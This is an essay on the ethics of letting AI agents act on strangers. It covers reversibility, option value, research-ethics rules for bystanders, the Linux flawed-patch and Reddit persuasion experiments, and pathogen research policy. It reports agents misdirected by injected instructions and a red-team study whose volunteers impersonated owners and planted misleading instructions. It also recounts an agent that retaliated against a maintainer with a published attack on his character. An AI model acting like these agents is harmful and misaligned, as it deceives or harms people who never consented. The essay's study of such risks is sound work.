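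Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where their program would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, an attacker had misdirected the agent and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The program would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change would have paused before 18. The program caught the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak, since the request itself can carry private data out. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. That is still about three requests for every two tasks, and nobody knows how carefully a person would have read them.

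Undoing an agent's action can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work in all four test files. A method that merged the versions kept that work, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. An operator who restores a team's shared document to fix an agent's mistake could therefore harm a colleague the agent had never affected.

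Online services could make more actions reversible. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that a service tell the program using it which actions can be undone, and until when. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of steps to reverse an action, and Waghmare and Sufi report that the system blocks actions it rates as too hard to reverse. Neither approach helps once an email has arrived. A framework could instead hold every message to a new recipient for an hour to give the operator time to cancel it.

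### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. Fisher (1997) restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can develop it later, after learning more about what each choice is worth. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores that later knowledge and picks today whichever choice has the higher average value.

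Fisher calls the amount this analysis leaves out the option value:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of learning the facts and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. This holds whether or not they dislike risk.

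The same reasoning applies to publishing a framework. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of a gain of 20 and a 20% chance of a loss of 50, in some common unit that covers everyone affected. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6, so a simple comparison of expected benefit and damage would allow it. Now suppose the developer can wait until it is clear which case holds, and that the delay reduces the gain from 20 to 18. The developer then releases the framework in the good case and keeps it private in the bad case, where nothing is lost. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, more than twice as much as releasing immediately.

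If the developer could recall a bad release at a loss of 5, releasing now would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15, which is better than waiting. With these invented numbers, waiting is better whenever the loss from a bad release would be more than 8. A company that runs agents on its own servers might therefore be right to launch a program immediately, while a developer who plans to publish the same code should wait.

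The practical importance of option value is uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the value they put on another year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. The chapter also notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a new forest can grow on cleared land even if it isn't the same as the old one.

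### When only use teaches

All of this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. If the developer learns nothing and releases the framework anyway, the delay only reduces the gain, and the expected value falls from 6 to 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 50 = 4.4. In this example, though, the delay would be worthwhile even if a test caught only one in six bad releases, as long as it rejected no good ones.

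Defenders of early release can object that developers can learn only from real use, because they can't foresee what thousands of operators and the strangers they affect will do. Yue's experience supports this objection. Weeks of using a test inbox didn't prepare her for what happened with a full one, and she called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake". In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California cited the incident at Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair, and asked how anyone could test such systems rigorously enough to trust them.

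But people can use a program before its developer gives up control of it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, compares immediate deployment, waiting and a pilot. A company that waits stays flexible but builds no capability, while a pilot provides experience and leaves the larger decision open. The developer of a framework could run it as a hosted service first, or give it to a few hundred volunteers whose agents can write only to other volunteers. A trial on the volunteers' full inboxes would probably have revealed the compaction problem. It would have revealed less about how strangers react, since people who sign up to receive an agent's email are unlikely to react as Pike did.

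*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision preserves a real option only if it limits the possible loss and leaves a meaningful choice for later. A pilot whose agents can email anyone doesn't limit the harm to people outside it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fell short on the second condition because it had no stopping rule.

What a developer learns can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research, and assumes that knowledge can lose value as systems become more capable. If half its value remains after each unit of progress, only an eighth remains after three units. In the model, pausing early is best when all the knowledge carries over and research stays equally productive, but more capable AI systems may make later research more productive. Similarly, a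 pilot of Autark with 2026 models could reveal little about how it will behave with 2028 models.

Delay can also harm people. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where damage builds up while governments wait for better science. Someone who has written a safer framework than those available has a similar reason to publish it soon, because operators will keep using the others in the meantime.

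### What a stranger can withdraw from

A person can withdraw consent to an action only while somebody can still stop it, and can withdraw completely only if somebody can also repair what has already happened. A forum member who regrets talking to an agent can ask its operator to remove it and delete its notes, but can't make other members forget what it wrote about them. When an action is irreversible, a refusal is fully effective only if it comes before the action. This gives an operator a strong reason to ask before an agent publishes something about a person, and a much weaker one before it sends a tradesman an enquiry that takes half a minute of his time.

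It also matters who decides that a repair is good enough. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action is compensable if the party on whose behalf the agent acts accepts the remaining difference. That party is normally the operator, so an operator could decide that a refund is enough without asking the person who lost money. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can cause serious harm or affect people before compensation arrives.

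An action can wrong someone even if it is fully reversed. The gym whose booking site an OpenClaw agent tested could presumably have restored the cancelled reservation in a minute, perhaps before the customer noticed. But the agent would still have used that customer's place on the waiting list for an experiment, to its operator's advantage. A reversibility threshold would protect people even less when an agent reads their messages. Reading a mailbox changes nothing in it, so it has no effect by Waghmare and Sufi's definition, and the agent may do it without asking anybody.

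## How does research ethics treat people who are exposed but never enrolled?

Research ethics is stricter about reading other people's mail than a reversibility threshold is. Under American rules, a scientist who collects identifiable private messages to study the people who wrote them makes those people research subjects, even without contacting them, and normally needs their consent. Operators often describe their projects as experiments, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. But the rules for experiments apply mainly to universities and hospitals, and they barely address people a study endangers but does not enroll.

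### Who counts as a human subject

US federal departments share a policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information, either by intervening or interacting with the person and studying the result, or by obtaining or generating private information that identifies them. Interaction includes any communication between the investigator and the person. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for the research.

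Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. A researcher whose agent stores a private group chat to study its members therefore makes them research subjects. MJ Rathbun's search through Shambaugh's public contributions wouldn't have made Shambaugh a subject on this ground, because anyone could already read those contributions.

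AI Village's email to Pike is harder to classify, and a review board could reasonably decide either way. The email was certainly communication, and Sage wanted recipients to confirm that they appreciated it. But Sage was studying its agents, and the definition covers only people *about whom* the investigator gathers information.

Some ethicists want a broader definition of a research subject. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* counts anyone whose interests a study's interventions may compromise, including people affected when researchers deliberately change their environment. Pike would probably qualify, because this definition doesn't depend on whom Sage was studying.

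### Going ahead without consent

Before a study begins, an institutional review board, usually shortened to IRB, checks how the researchers will obtain informed consent. It has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. The board can waive consent if it finds that a study meets five conditions:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no likelier or worse than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
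2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study with the identities removed.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards.

Boards do grant such waivers for approaching strangers. In *Examining the ‘cosmetics placebo effect’*, a student at Gettysburg College asked 626 people for donations to the American Red Cross. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have changed how people behaved, and the college's board waived the requirement. The researchers also had a permit from the town and authorisation from the Red Cross. So research ethics does not absolutely forbid contacting people who haven't agreed, and is more permissive on this point than the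 contact rule.

AI Village's thank-you notes might meet the minimal-risk condition, since unwanted email is part of daily life, but they would be less likely to meet the practicability condition. The Gettysburg researchers were measuring people's reactions, so they needed people who didn't know they were in a study. Sage mainly wanted to see what its agents would do, and it could have learned much of that by having them email people who had signed up.

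One of the Common Rule's exemptions covers brief, harmless interventions, such as an online game. It applies only to adults who agree in advance, and only if the investigator has no reason to think they will find the intervention offensive. If the researchers mislead people about the nature or purpose of the study, those people must have known beforehand that this might happen and authorised it. A researcher who wants to deceive people without that agreement needs a waiver from the board.

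### Why a hobbyist usually falls outside

None of this binds most hobbyists. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so it doesn't cover someone who pays for their own model and server. It also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A project that gives an agent $4.75 and a day to double it, with no comparison and no plan for analysing the result, probably isn't research by that definition, so careless design can leave an operator with fewer obligations.

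The article about Shambaugh would fall outside the Common Rule for another reason. The rule excludes journalism and biography that focus directly on the individuals concerned. This exclusion is meant to let reporters investigate politicians without a review board's approval, and it would be odd to extend it to an agent whose operator hadn't read the article. Either way, the rule wouldn't have required anyone to review the article.

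An experiment can fall outside the rule's jurisdiction and still be unacceptable. Hobbyists can still use the waiver conditions to assess their own experiments. Someone who can't explain why an agent needs to involve strangers without their knowledge, or who doesn't intend to tell them afterwards, would have a weak application even to a lenient board.

### The bystander's position

The Tuskegee study, the best-known scandal in American research ethics, also harmed people who were never subjects. The US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis and left them untreated, and some infected their families. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from a committee that advises the health secretary, records that from 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

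The rules still contain very little about people who are exposed but never enrolled. Institutions must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and fetuses and newborns have special protections. Otherwise, the criteria for approving a study mention only risks to subjects. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* describes a case similar to an agent in a group chat. Sensors worn by a volunteer may record people nearby, who don't meet the definition of a subject, so a review board may never consider their rights. One participant worried that location tracking could create legal risks for undocumented people travelling with a volunteer.

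Bioethicists disagree about what researchers owe bystanders, but few think that every bystander must consent. Steel (2026) argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that the problem of paralysis arises here too, since nearly every trial affects outsiders, even if only by making it harder to park near the clinic. Steel also describes someone who must either drive away from a flat, which slightly endangers pedestrians, or stay there, which slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. The pedestrians and the neighbour therefore can't both have a right to forbid the risk to themselves.

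Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, gives a moral reason for treating subjects and bystanders differently. Researchers use subjects as a means of conducting the study, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risk. They might endanger bystanders but don't use them, and Walen argues that consent is more often unnecessary for bystanders facing similar risks. This is close to the earlier distinction between use and risk for agents, and it groups Pike with the subjects, even if Sage wasn't studying him. An ordinary correspondent whose email an agent happens to read during a test of its calendar skills is much more like a bystander.

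### How much risk may a bystander bear?

Even when researchers don't need bystanders' consent, they still need to limit the risk to them. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health consulted experts about a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus. According to *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a workshop summary from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, the experts accepted the risk to consenting volunteers. But nobody knew how long those volunteers could pass the virus to a sexual partner or fetus. The experts recommended that the risk to third parties be near zero, which wasn't achievable at the time, and advised against the trial. They also doubted that its social value was great enough, because vaccine developers didn't plan to wait for its results.

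Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of the workshop's speakers, objected that a near-zero limit gives bystanders more protection than subjects enrolled under a waiver, for whom the limit is minimal risk. Treating the two alike would raise the bystander's limit to minimal risk. Fernandez Lynch also considered a looser standard from negligence law, which lets people impose risks without consent or compensation as long as they behave reasonably. Whether they do depends on the value of the activity, whether there are safer ways to do it, and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. The choice between minimal and reasonable risk depends on whether research risks are special or are much like the other risks people impose on one another.

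These limits would give different results for a hobbyist whose agent can write to 300 strangers. A near-zero limit would mean keeping the agent away from outside mail. A minimal-risk limit would allow a thank-you note but probably not a real chance of a researched attack on a named volunteer. A reasonableness standard would require the operator to explain what the experiment was for and why nobody read the messages before they were sent. But Fernandez Lynch was discussing physical harm, and doctors have far better data on the risk of infection than anyone has on the risk of an agent behaving badly.

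Seema Shah, another speaker, saw no good moral distinction between bystanders and participants who haven't consented. Shah thought unfamiliar risks called for particular caution, since people can't protect themselves against something they have never heard of. A doctor might at least think of an infection that a traveler had brought home from the tropics. In February 2026 very few maintainers would have expected a rejected contribution to lead to an article about their character.

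Nir Eyal, who moderated the same session, noted that some people might give bystanders even more protection than subjects, but asked whether researchers could be overprotective. He also pointed out that the chance of harming somebody grows with the number of people exposed. If 300 strangers each face the invented one-in-a-thousand risk used earlier, the chance that at least one of them has an ordeal is about 26%. A board that looks only at each person's risk could miss this.

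Jonathan Herington would start from justice instead of individual consent. He asked which risks a person should be able to veto, and suggested those that affect bodily autonomy, personal conscience or equal citizenship. The other questions are how much risk is reasonable and whether the people who bear it also benefit. An unwanted email is hardly a matter of conscience, so on this view a recipient's complaint would probably be that it is unfair for them to bear the risk while the operator benefits.

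### Who should look after bystanders?

David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that review boards should consider risks to third parties, because researchers have a general duty to avoid doing harm. At the workshop, Resnik limited this to identifiable people and groups whom the research may directly affect, since protecting everybody else starts to look like general policymaking. Shah disagreed, because a volunteer's behaviour can endanger people whom no researcher could have named beforehand. An agent's operator may also not know the recipients when the agent starts, but the agent has to find each address before writing to it, so a framework that pauses at that point gives the operator a list of names.

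Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, replied to Resnik and Sharp that review boards are the wrong bodies to protect third parties. They can't make general policy or coordinate their decisions, and research without human subjects, such as work on plants or nanotechnology, can also endanger outsiders. Protecting bystanders may also conflict with protecting subjects. Finally, Hausman argues that people who have consented to a known and partly compensated risk need different protection from people who can't escape an unknown one, and that a board responsible for both groups is likely to apply the same standard to both.

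Hausman tested his view on a plan by surgeons at the University of Wisconsin to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the operation could have introduced a new disease into the human population. The university's board considered only the patient, and only after learning that others had been alerted to the wider danger. Hausman wanted representative institutions to make rules for such risks and give the people exposed a say.

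Jonathan Kimmelman defended a narrow role for boards because no other established mechanism seemed able to fill it. A board would ask whether a study endangers bystanders, whether somebody else is already managing the danger, and if not, whether the researchers have a sound plan. It could also reclassify some bystanders as subjects and require their consent. SACHRP took a similar position in 2022. It said boards should try to minimise risks to people outside a study, but review only risks that are above minimal and follow fairly directly from the research. Boards may also decide to inform the people exposed. The committee's definition of "non-subjects" assumes that these people don't give consent in advance.

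Whether someone is a subject can therefore matter more than how much danger they face. If Pike was a subject, Sage would have needed his consent or a waiver even for a harmless email, but if he was a bystander, a board following the committee's advice would have had no reason to discuss him.

### The Menlo Report

In computer research, the people affected may be on another continent, and the researcher may know them only as network addresses. Suppose criminals have taken over thousands of home computers, and a security researcher gains control of the network to study it. The researcher may see the owners' private data and could break their machines with a badly chosen command, but nobody can get consent from all the owners beforehand.

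The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to deal with cases like this. It starts from the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which underlie the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. The Menlo Report adds respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for the results. It also extends respect for persons to people a study affects but does not target. Before they begin, researchers are supposed to identify everyone with a stake in the work and consider the possible harm to each group.

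The Menlo Report fits agents better than the Common Rule does, because the duty it describes doesn't depend on whose data the researcher studies. Before Sage told its agents to reduce poverty, an analysis of this kind would have listed the charities they were likely to contact and the people who might rely on their benefits tool. But the report doesn't give those charities a veto, and researchers can ignore it because it is only guidance.

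### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether an attacker could introduce security flaws into open-source software by hiding them in small, useful-looking corrections. Under invented names, they emailed a few short patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Three of the patches were flawed, by the researchers' own count. Each flawed patch fixed a minor bug but would have let the kernel keep using memory it had already released, a mistake attackers can exploit.

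To protect Linux's users, the researchers planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch and to supply a correct version, so that the bad code would never enter the kernel. They kept the patches to a few lines to limit the time maintainers would lose. But they told none of the maintainers in advance, because maintainers who expected flawed patches would have looked for them.

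The researchers hadn't thought of the work as research on humans, so they went to the university's board only after the experiment. The board determined that it wasn't human research. The researchers reasoned that they had studied the process for accepting patches, not the people who operate it, and had collected no personal information. That distinction is weak when the process consists of people reading email. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* describes the same gap in health research, where studies of medical practices and hospitals formally had no human subjects, yet the staff who answered the researchers' questions could have faced discipline or lost their jobs.

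The dispute became public in April 2021, when another member of the group sent the maintainers some poor patches. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool and had nothing to do with the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, did not believe this explanation. He told the group that the community did not appreciate being experimented on, banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier contributions. The university suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

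Volunteers then rechecked 435 contributions from people at the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Most of the rest had already been fixed or were obsolete. The Linux Foundation's technical board concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the flawed patches from the experiment.

The precautions prevented damage to the software. The greater harm came from the loss of trust, and most of the people affected had never seen the original patches. It is debatable how much of that harm to attribute to the experiment, since the maintainers chose to recheck everything. But because of what the researchers had done, the maintainers could no longer assume that a contribution from the university was honest.

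The researchers could have used a less deceptive design by asking a few of the project's leaders for permission and leaving the other reviewers uninformed, as companies do when they hire someone to test their security. Those reviewers still wouldn't have consented individually, but somebody with authority over the project would have agreed on its behalf and could have stopped the test.

### Persuasion on Reddit

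Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts that posed as ordinary members to publish more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview. In this Reddit community of nearly four million members, people post opinions, invite others to change them, and award a mark called a delta to comments that succeed.

The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Some responded only to the post, while others also used the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the author's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained to write like the forum's successful commenters. The accounts also posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to the researchers' draft, the comments earned deltas three to six times as often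 as the human baseline.

The researchers wrote that a person checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared. That would satisfy Willison's demand for human review, but it didn't help a member who thought they were confiding in another survivor. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and said it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

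The university's ethics committee had considered the project in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers didn't disclose theirs. They argued that people had to be unaware for the test to be realistic, and that society needed to know how persuasive these systems were before somebody used them maliciously.

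The researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators informed the members in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that people came to the forum to talk with other people and hadn't agreed to be experimented on, and that the researchers had moved from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without a new review. They also doubted that the deception was necessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum without placing bots among its members.

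The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly, including by coordinating with the affected communities beforehand. It initially declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

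Under the waiver conditions, much of the disagreement would be about whether the risk was minimal. Arguing with strangers online is ordinary, and so is being lied to by them, but it is less ordinary for a program to infer someone's politics and ethnicity in order to choose an argument. Even if the risk was minimal, reviewers would still have to consider the condition about rights and welfare, and whether a study on volunteers could have answered enough of the same question. Unlike the maintainers in Minnesota's experiment, these people clearly met the definition of a subject, because the researchers recorded whether each one changed their mind. A committee reviewed the plan, had doubts and left the decision with the researchers.

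### Keeping the experiment among volunteers

Researchers who infect volunteers can also isolate them. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that strict isolation can reduce the danger to outsiders almost to zero and so remove the need for their consent. The burden then falls on the participants. The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* mentions a malaria study that paid each subject $2,300 for about 40 days of observation. Confinement doesn't burden an AI agent, so the main drawbacks of isolating one are expense and reduced realism.

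*Agents of Chaos* came close to this design in February 2026. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, which stayed on day and night, and an owner who could change its permissions. The agents used private Discord servers and their own email accounts, had unrestricted access to the command line, and could rewrite their own instructions. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let several people who don't trust one another use the same agent.

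Twenty AI researchers volunteered to interact with the agents over two weeks. The organisers encouraged them to impersonate owners, plant misleading instructions and try other ways to make the agents fail. Most of the people exposed to the agents' mistakes had therefore chosen to look for those mistakes.

Even this boundary had a weakness. The organisers began by giving the agents the names of colleagues in the laboratory and telling them to find their email addresses and send a greeting. In the study's account, this came before the open invitation, so some colleagues may have heard from an agent before anyone asked them to take part. The agents sometimes failed to find the right address, and a person had to redirect them. An agent with a working email account can reach an outsider by using a wrong address. A stricter design would let the mail server deliver only to a list of participants.

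The loss of realism was easier to accept because the study was meant to show that certain weaknesses exist, rather than to estimate how often agents fail. One clear example is enough to show a weakness, and twenty specialists trying to break a system can find such examples quickly. Their results are a poor guide to how often an agent would go wrong in a quiet household, or to what a charity worker would make of its email. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the experiment was a limited test of what an agent does when left alone for weeks.

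Researchers could recover some of this realism without using strangers. Volunteers could agree in advance that an agent may contact them at some point in the next six months and conceal what it is. The Common Rule requires this kind of permission for its exemption on deception. The volunteers would probably be more suspicious than usual for the first few weeks. Researchers could wait until the suspicion wore off, but the sample would still leave out the people who object most strongly.

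## What do the norms of dual-use biology show?

Biologists who study dangerous viruses also depend on isolation, with sealed rooms, filtered air and vaccinated staff. But an escaped virus could infect people who had never heard of the laboratory, in countries with no authority over it. This work is the best-known kind of dual-use research, which is done for good ends but could be used to cause serious harm. Governments and journals have argued for more than twenty years about which of these experiments to allow and which results to print. In the United States, they have used lists of dangerous agents and outcomes to select projects for review, and have mostly weighed expected harm against benefit, with consent playing a much smaller part.

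### A bird flu that spread between ferrets

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. To find out whether it could, two groups altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier told a conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked and that this was "very bad news".

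Both groups had finished their experiments and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* before the dispute began. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, what should happen to the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health. It worried less, at least at first, about accidents in other laboratories that might repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication.

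Fouchier wanted the papers printed in full. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that he thought countries with infected birds could watch for the mutations and stamp out any outbreak that had them. He also thought terrorists had much easier options. In January 2012 he, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

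The board changed its mind in March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. It now thought the revised papers wouldn't immediately help anyone do harm, and that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. Both papers appeared that year.

The board had reversed its advice within four months using the same kind of weighing, partly because the papers had changed and partly because its members judged the evidence differently. Its advice also came too late to affect the risk, however small, of a laboratory accident, which people living nearby had already faced during the experiments. The board could advise only on what strangers might do with the results.

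### Lists of agents and tests of outcomes

The United States issued its first general policy for such research the same month. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how it worked. Reviewers first checked whether a federally funded project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. They then asked whether the researchers could reasonably anticipate any of seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. If both were true, they judged whether somebody could directly misapply the results to threaten people, crops or the environment. If so, the funding agency weighed the project's risks and benefits and could refuse to pay for it.

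A list of pathogens is quick to check but misses dangerous ones that aren't on it. In 2013 the health department wrote stricter rules for H5N1, then had to extend them within months when another bird flu, H7N9, killed people in China. The following year, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House responded by pausing funds for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2016 the advisory board recommended that reviewers stop relying on the names of pathogens and look closely at any experiment likely to produce one that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. In 2017 the government adopted this capability threshold, under which projects that met it got extra scrutiny and their funding depended on a judgement about harm and benefit.

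The 2013 rules also allowed researchers to create only viruses that might arise in nature, a criterion that Epstein calls "No Blue Sky" and considers the most important. Work on any other virus would prepare the world for a disease whose only likely source was the laboratory. This criterion assesses marginal risk with nature as the baseline, which doesn't become more dangerous each time a competitor publishes something. The 2017 version loosened the principle to allow work on any "credible source" of a future pandemic, because limiting work to viruses that could evolve naturally would have excluded other credible threats.

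Some researchers complained that they couldn't anticipate the properties of a virus they hadn't made yet. Epstein replies that a rule about whether to do an experiment has to rely on anticipation, since it makes no sense to finish the experiment first. An operator deciding whether to start an agent also has to rely on anticipating what it will do.

Only four proposals went through the extra review in about seven years. The health department approved two with changes, paid for the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the category or the policy missed most of the work it was meant to cover, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

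Even senior officials disagreed about what "gain-of-function" research meant. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the government's infectious disease institute, argued over whether the institute had funded such research in Wuhan. Paul meant research that made a virus more pathogenic, while Fauci meant research that required the special review. The Wuhan grant did contain one precise condition. If an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the researchers had to stop and report it. This rule is easier to follow than one about "dangerous" research because researchers can measure whether a virus has passed the limit.

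### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House combined its rules for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. More studies would need special review, though *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of federal oversight, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government wouldn't give the public detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024). Without that information, people who might be in danger can hardly object to a project, let alone consent to it. Epstein objected that the policy had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

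In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the existing policy. The order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies hadn't covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

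The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funds for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious damage to society:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- helping it defeat immunity or a vaccine
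- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A project that might produce one of these outcomes without aiming to can still get funding after a new national review body has examined the plans for preventing that outcome. The policy describes this as a move from lists to risk, although it still contains a list, which names outcomes instead of microbes.

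The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to review their own work in the same way.

ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls the policy "a single, clear standard". In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, however, Lipsitch expects anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut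 down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The 2025 suspension remains until the guidance and the review groups are in place.

The policy does not require the agreement of people who might catch an escaped virus. An institution's review group needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the policy encourages but does not require institutions to add people from the local community. The national body must report each year on its recommendations, so the public will learn something about its decisions, but only afterwards and with sensitive details removed.

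### An estimate of the danger to outsiders

Ten years before Lipsitch graded the 2024 policy, he and Galvani argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that research ethics had paid too little attention to experiments that endanger people who aren't participants. Their concern was new pathogens that spread easily, cause serious illness and to which people have little immunity. An accident with one of these could infect far more people than an accident with anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person.

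Their estimate starts from a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 years of work in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Ten such laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years. The chance of at least one infection in that time is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

Lipsitch and Galvani put the programme's chance of at least one infection at nearly 20%. They cite an estimate that an infection with a flu virus would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. Together, these figures give the programme about a 2% chance of starting a widespread outbreak. They also mention simple models in which one infection has between a 5% and a 60% chance of causing an outbreak, which would put the programme's risk between about 1% and 11%. Even a 1% risk is alarming if the outbreak could kill millions.

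Lipsitch and Galvani base their objection on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. They take two requirements from it, that the importance of the problem must justify the risk and that no safer method could give the same benefit. They leave out the Code's first and most famous requirement, the voluntary consent of the subject, although everyone such an outbreak might reach is a third party who never agreed to the risk. Asking everyone a flu pandemic could reach would be absurd, and their argument doesn't need consent, because if a safer experiment would do as well, the dangerous one is unjustified whatever people might have agreed to.

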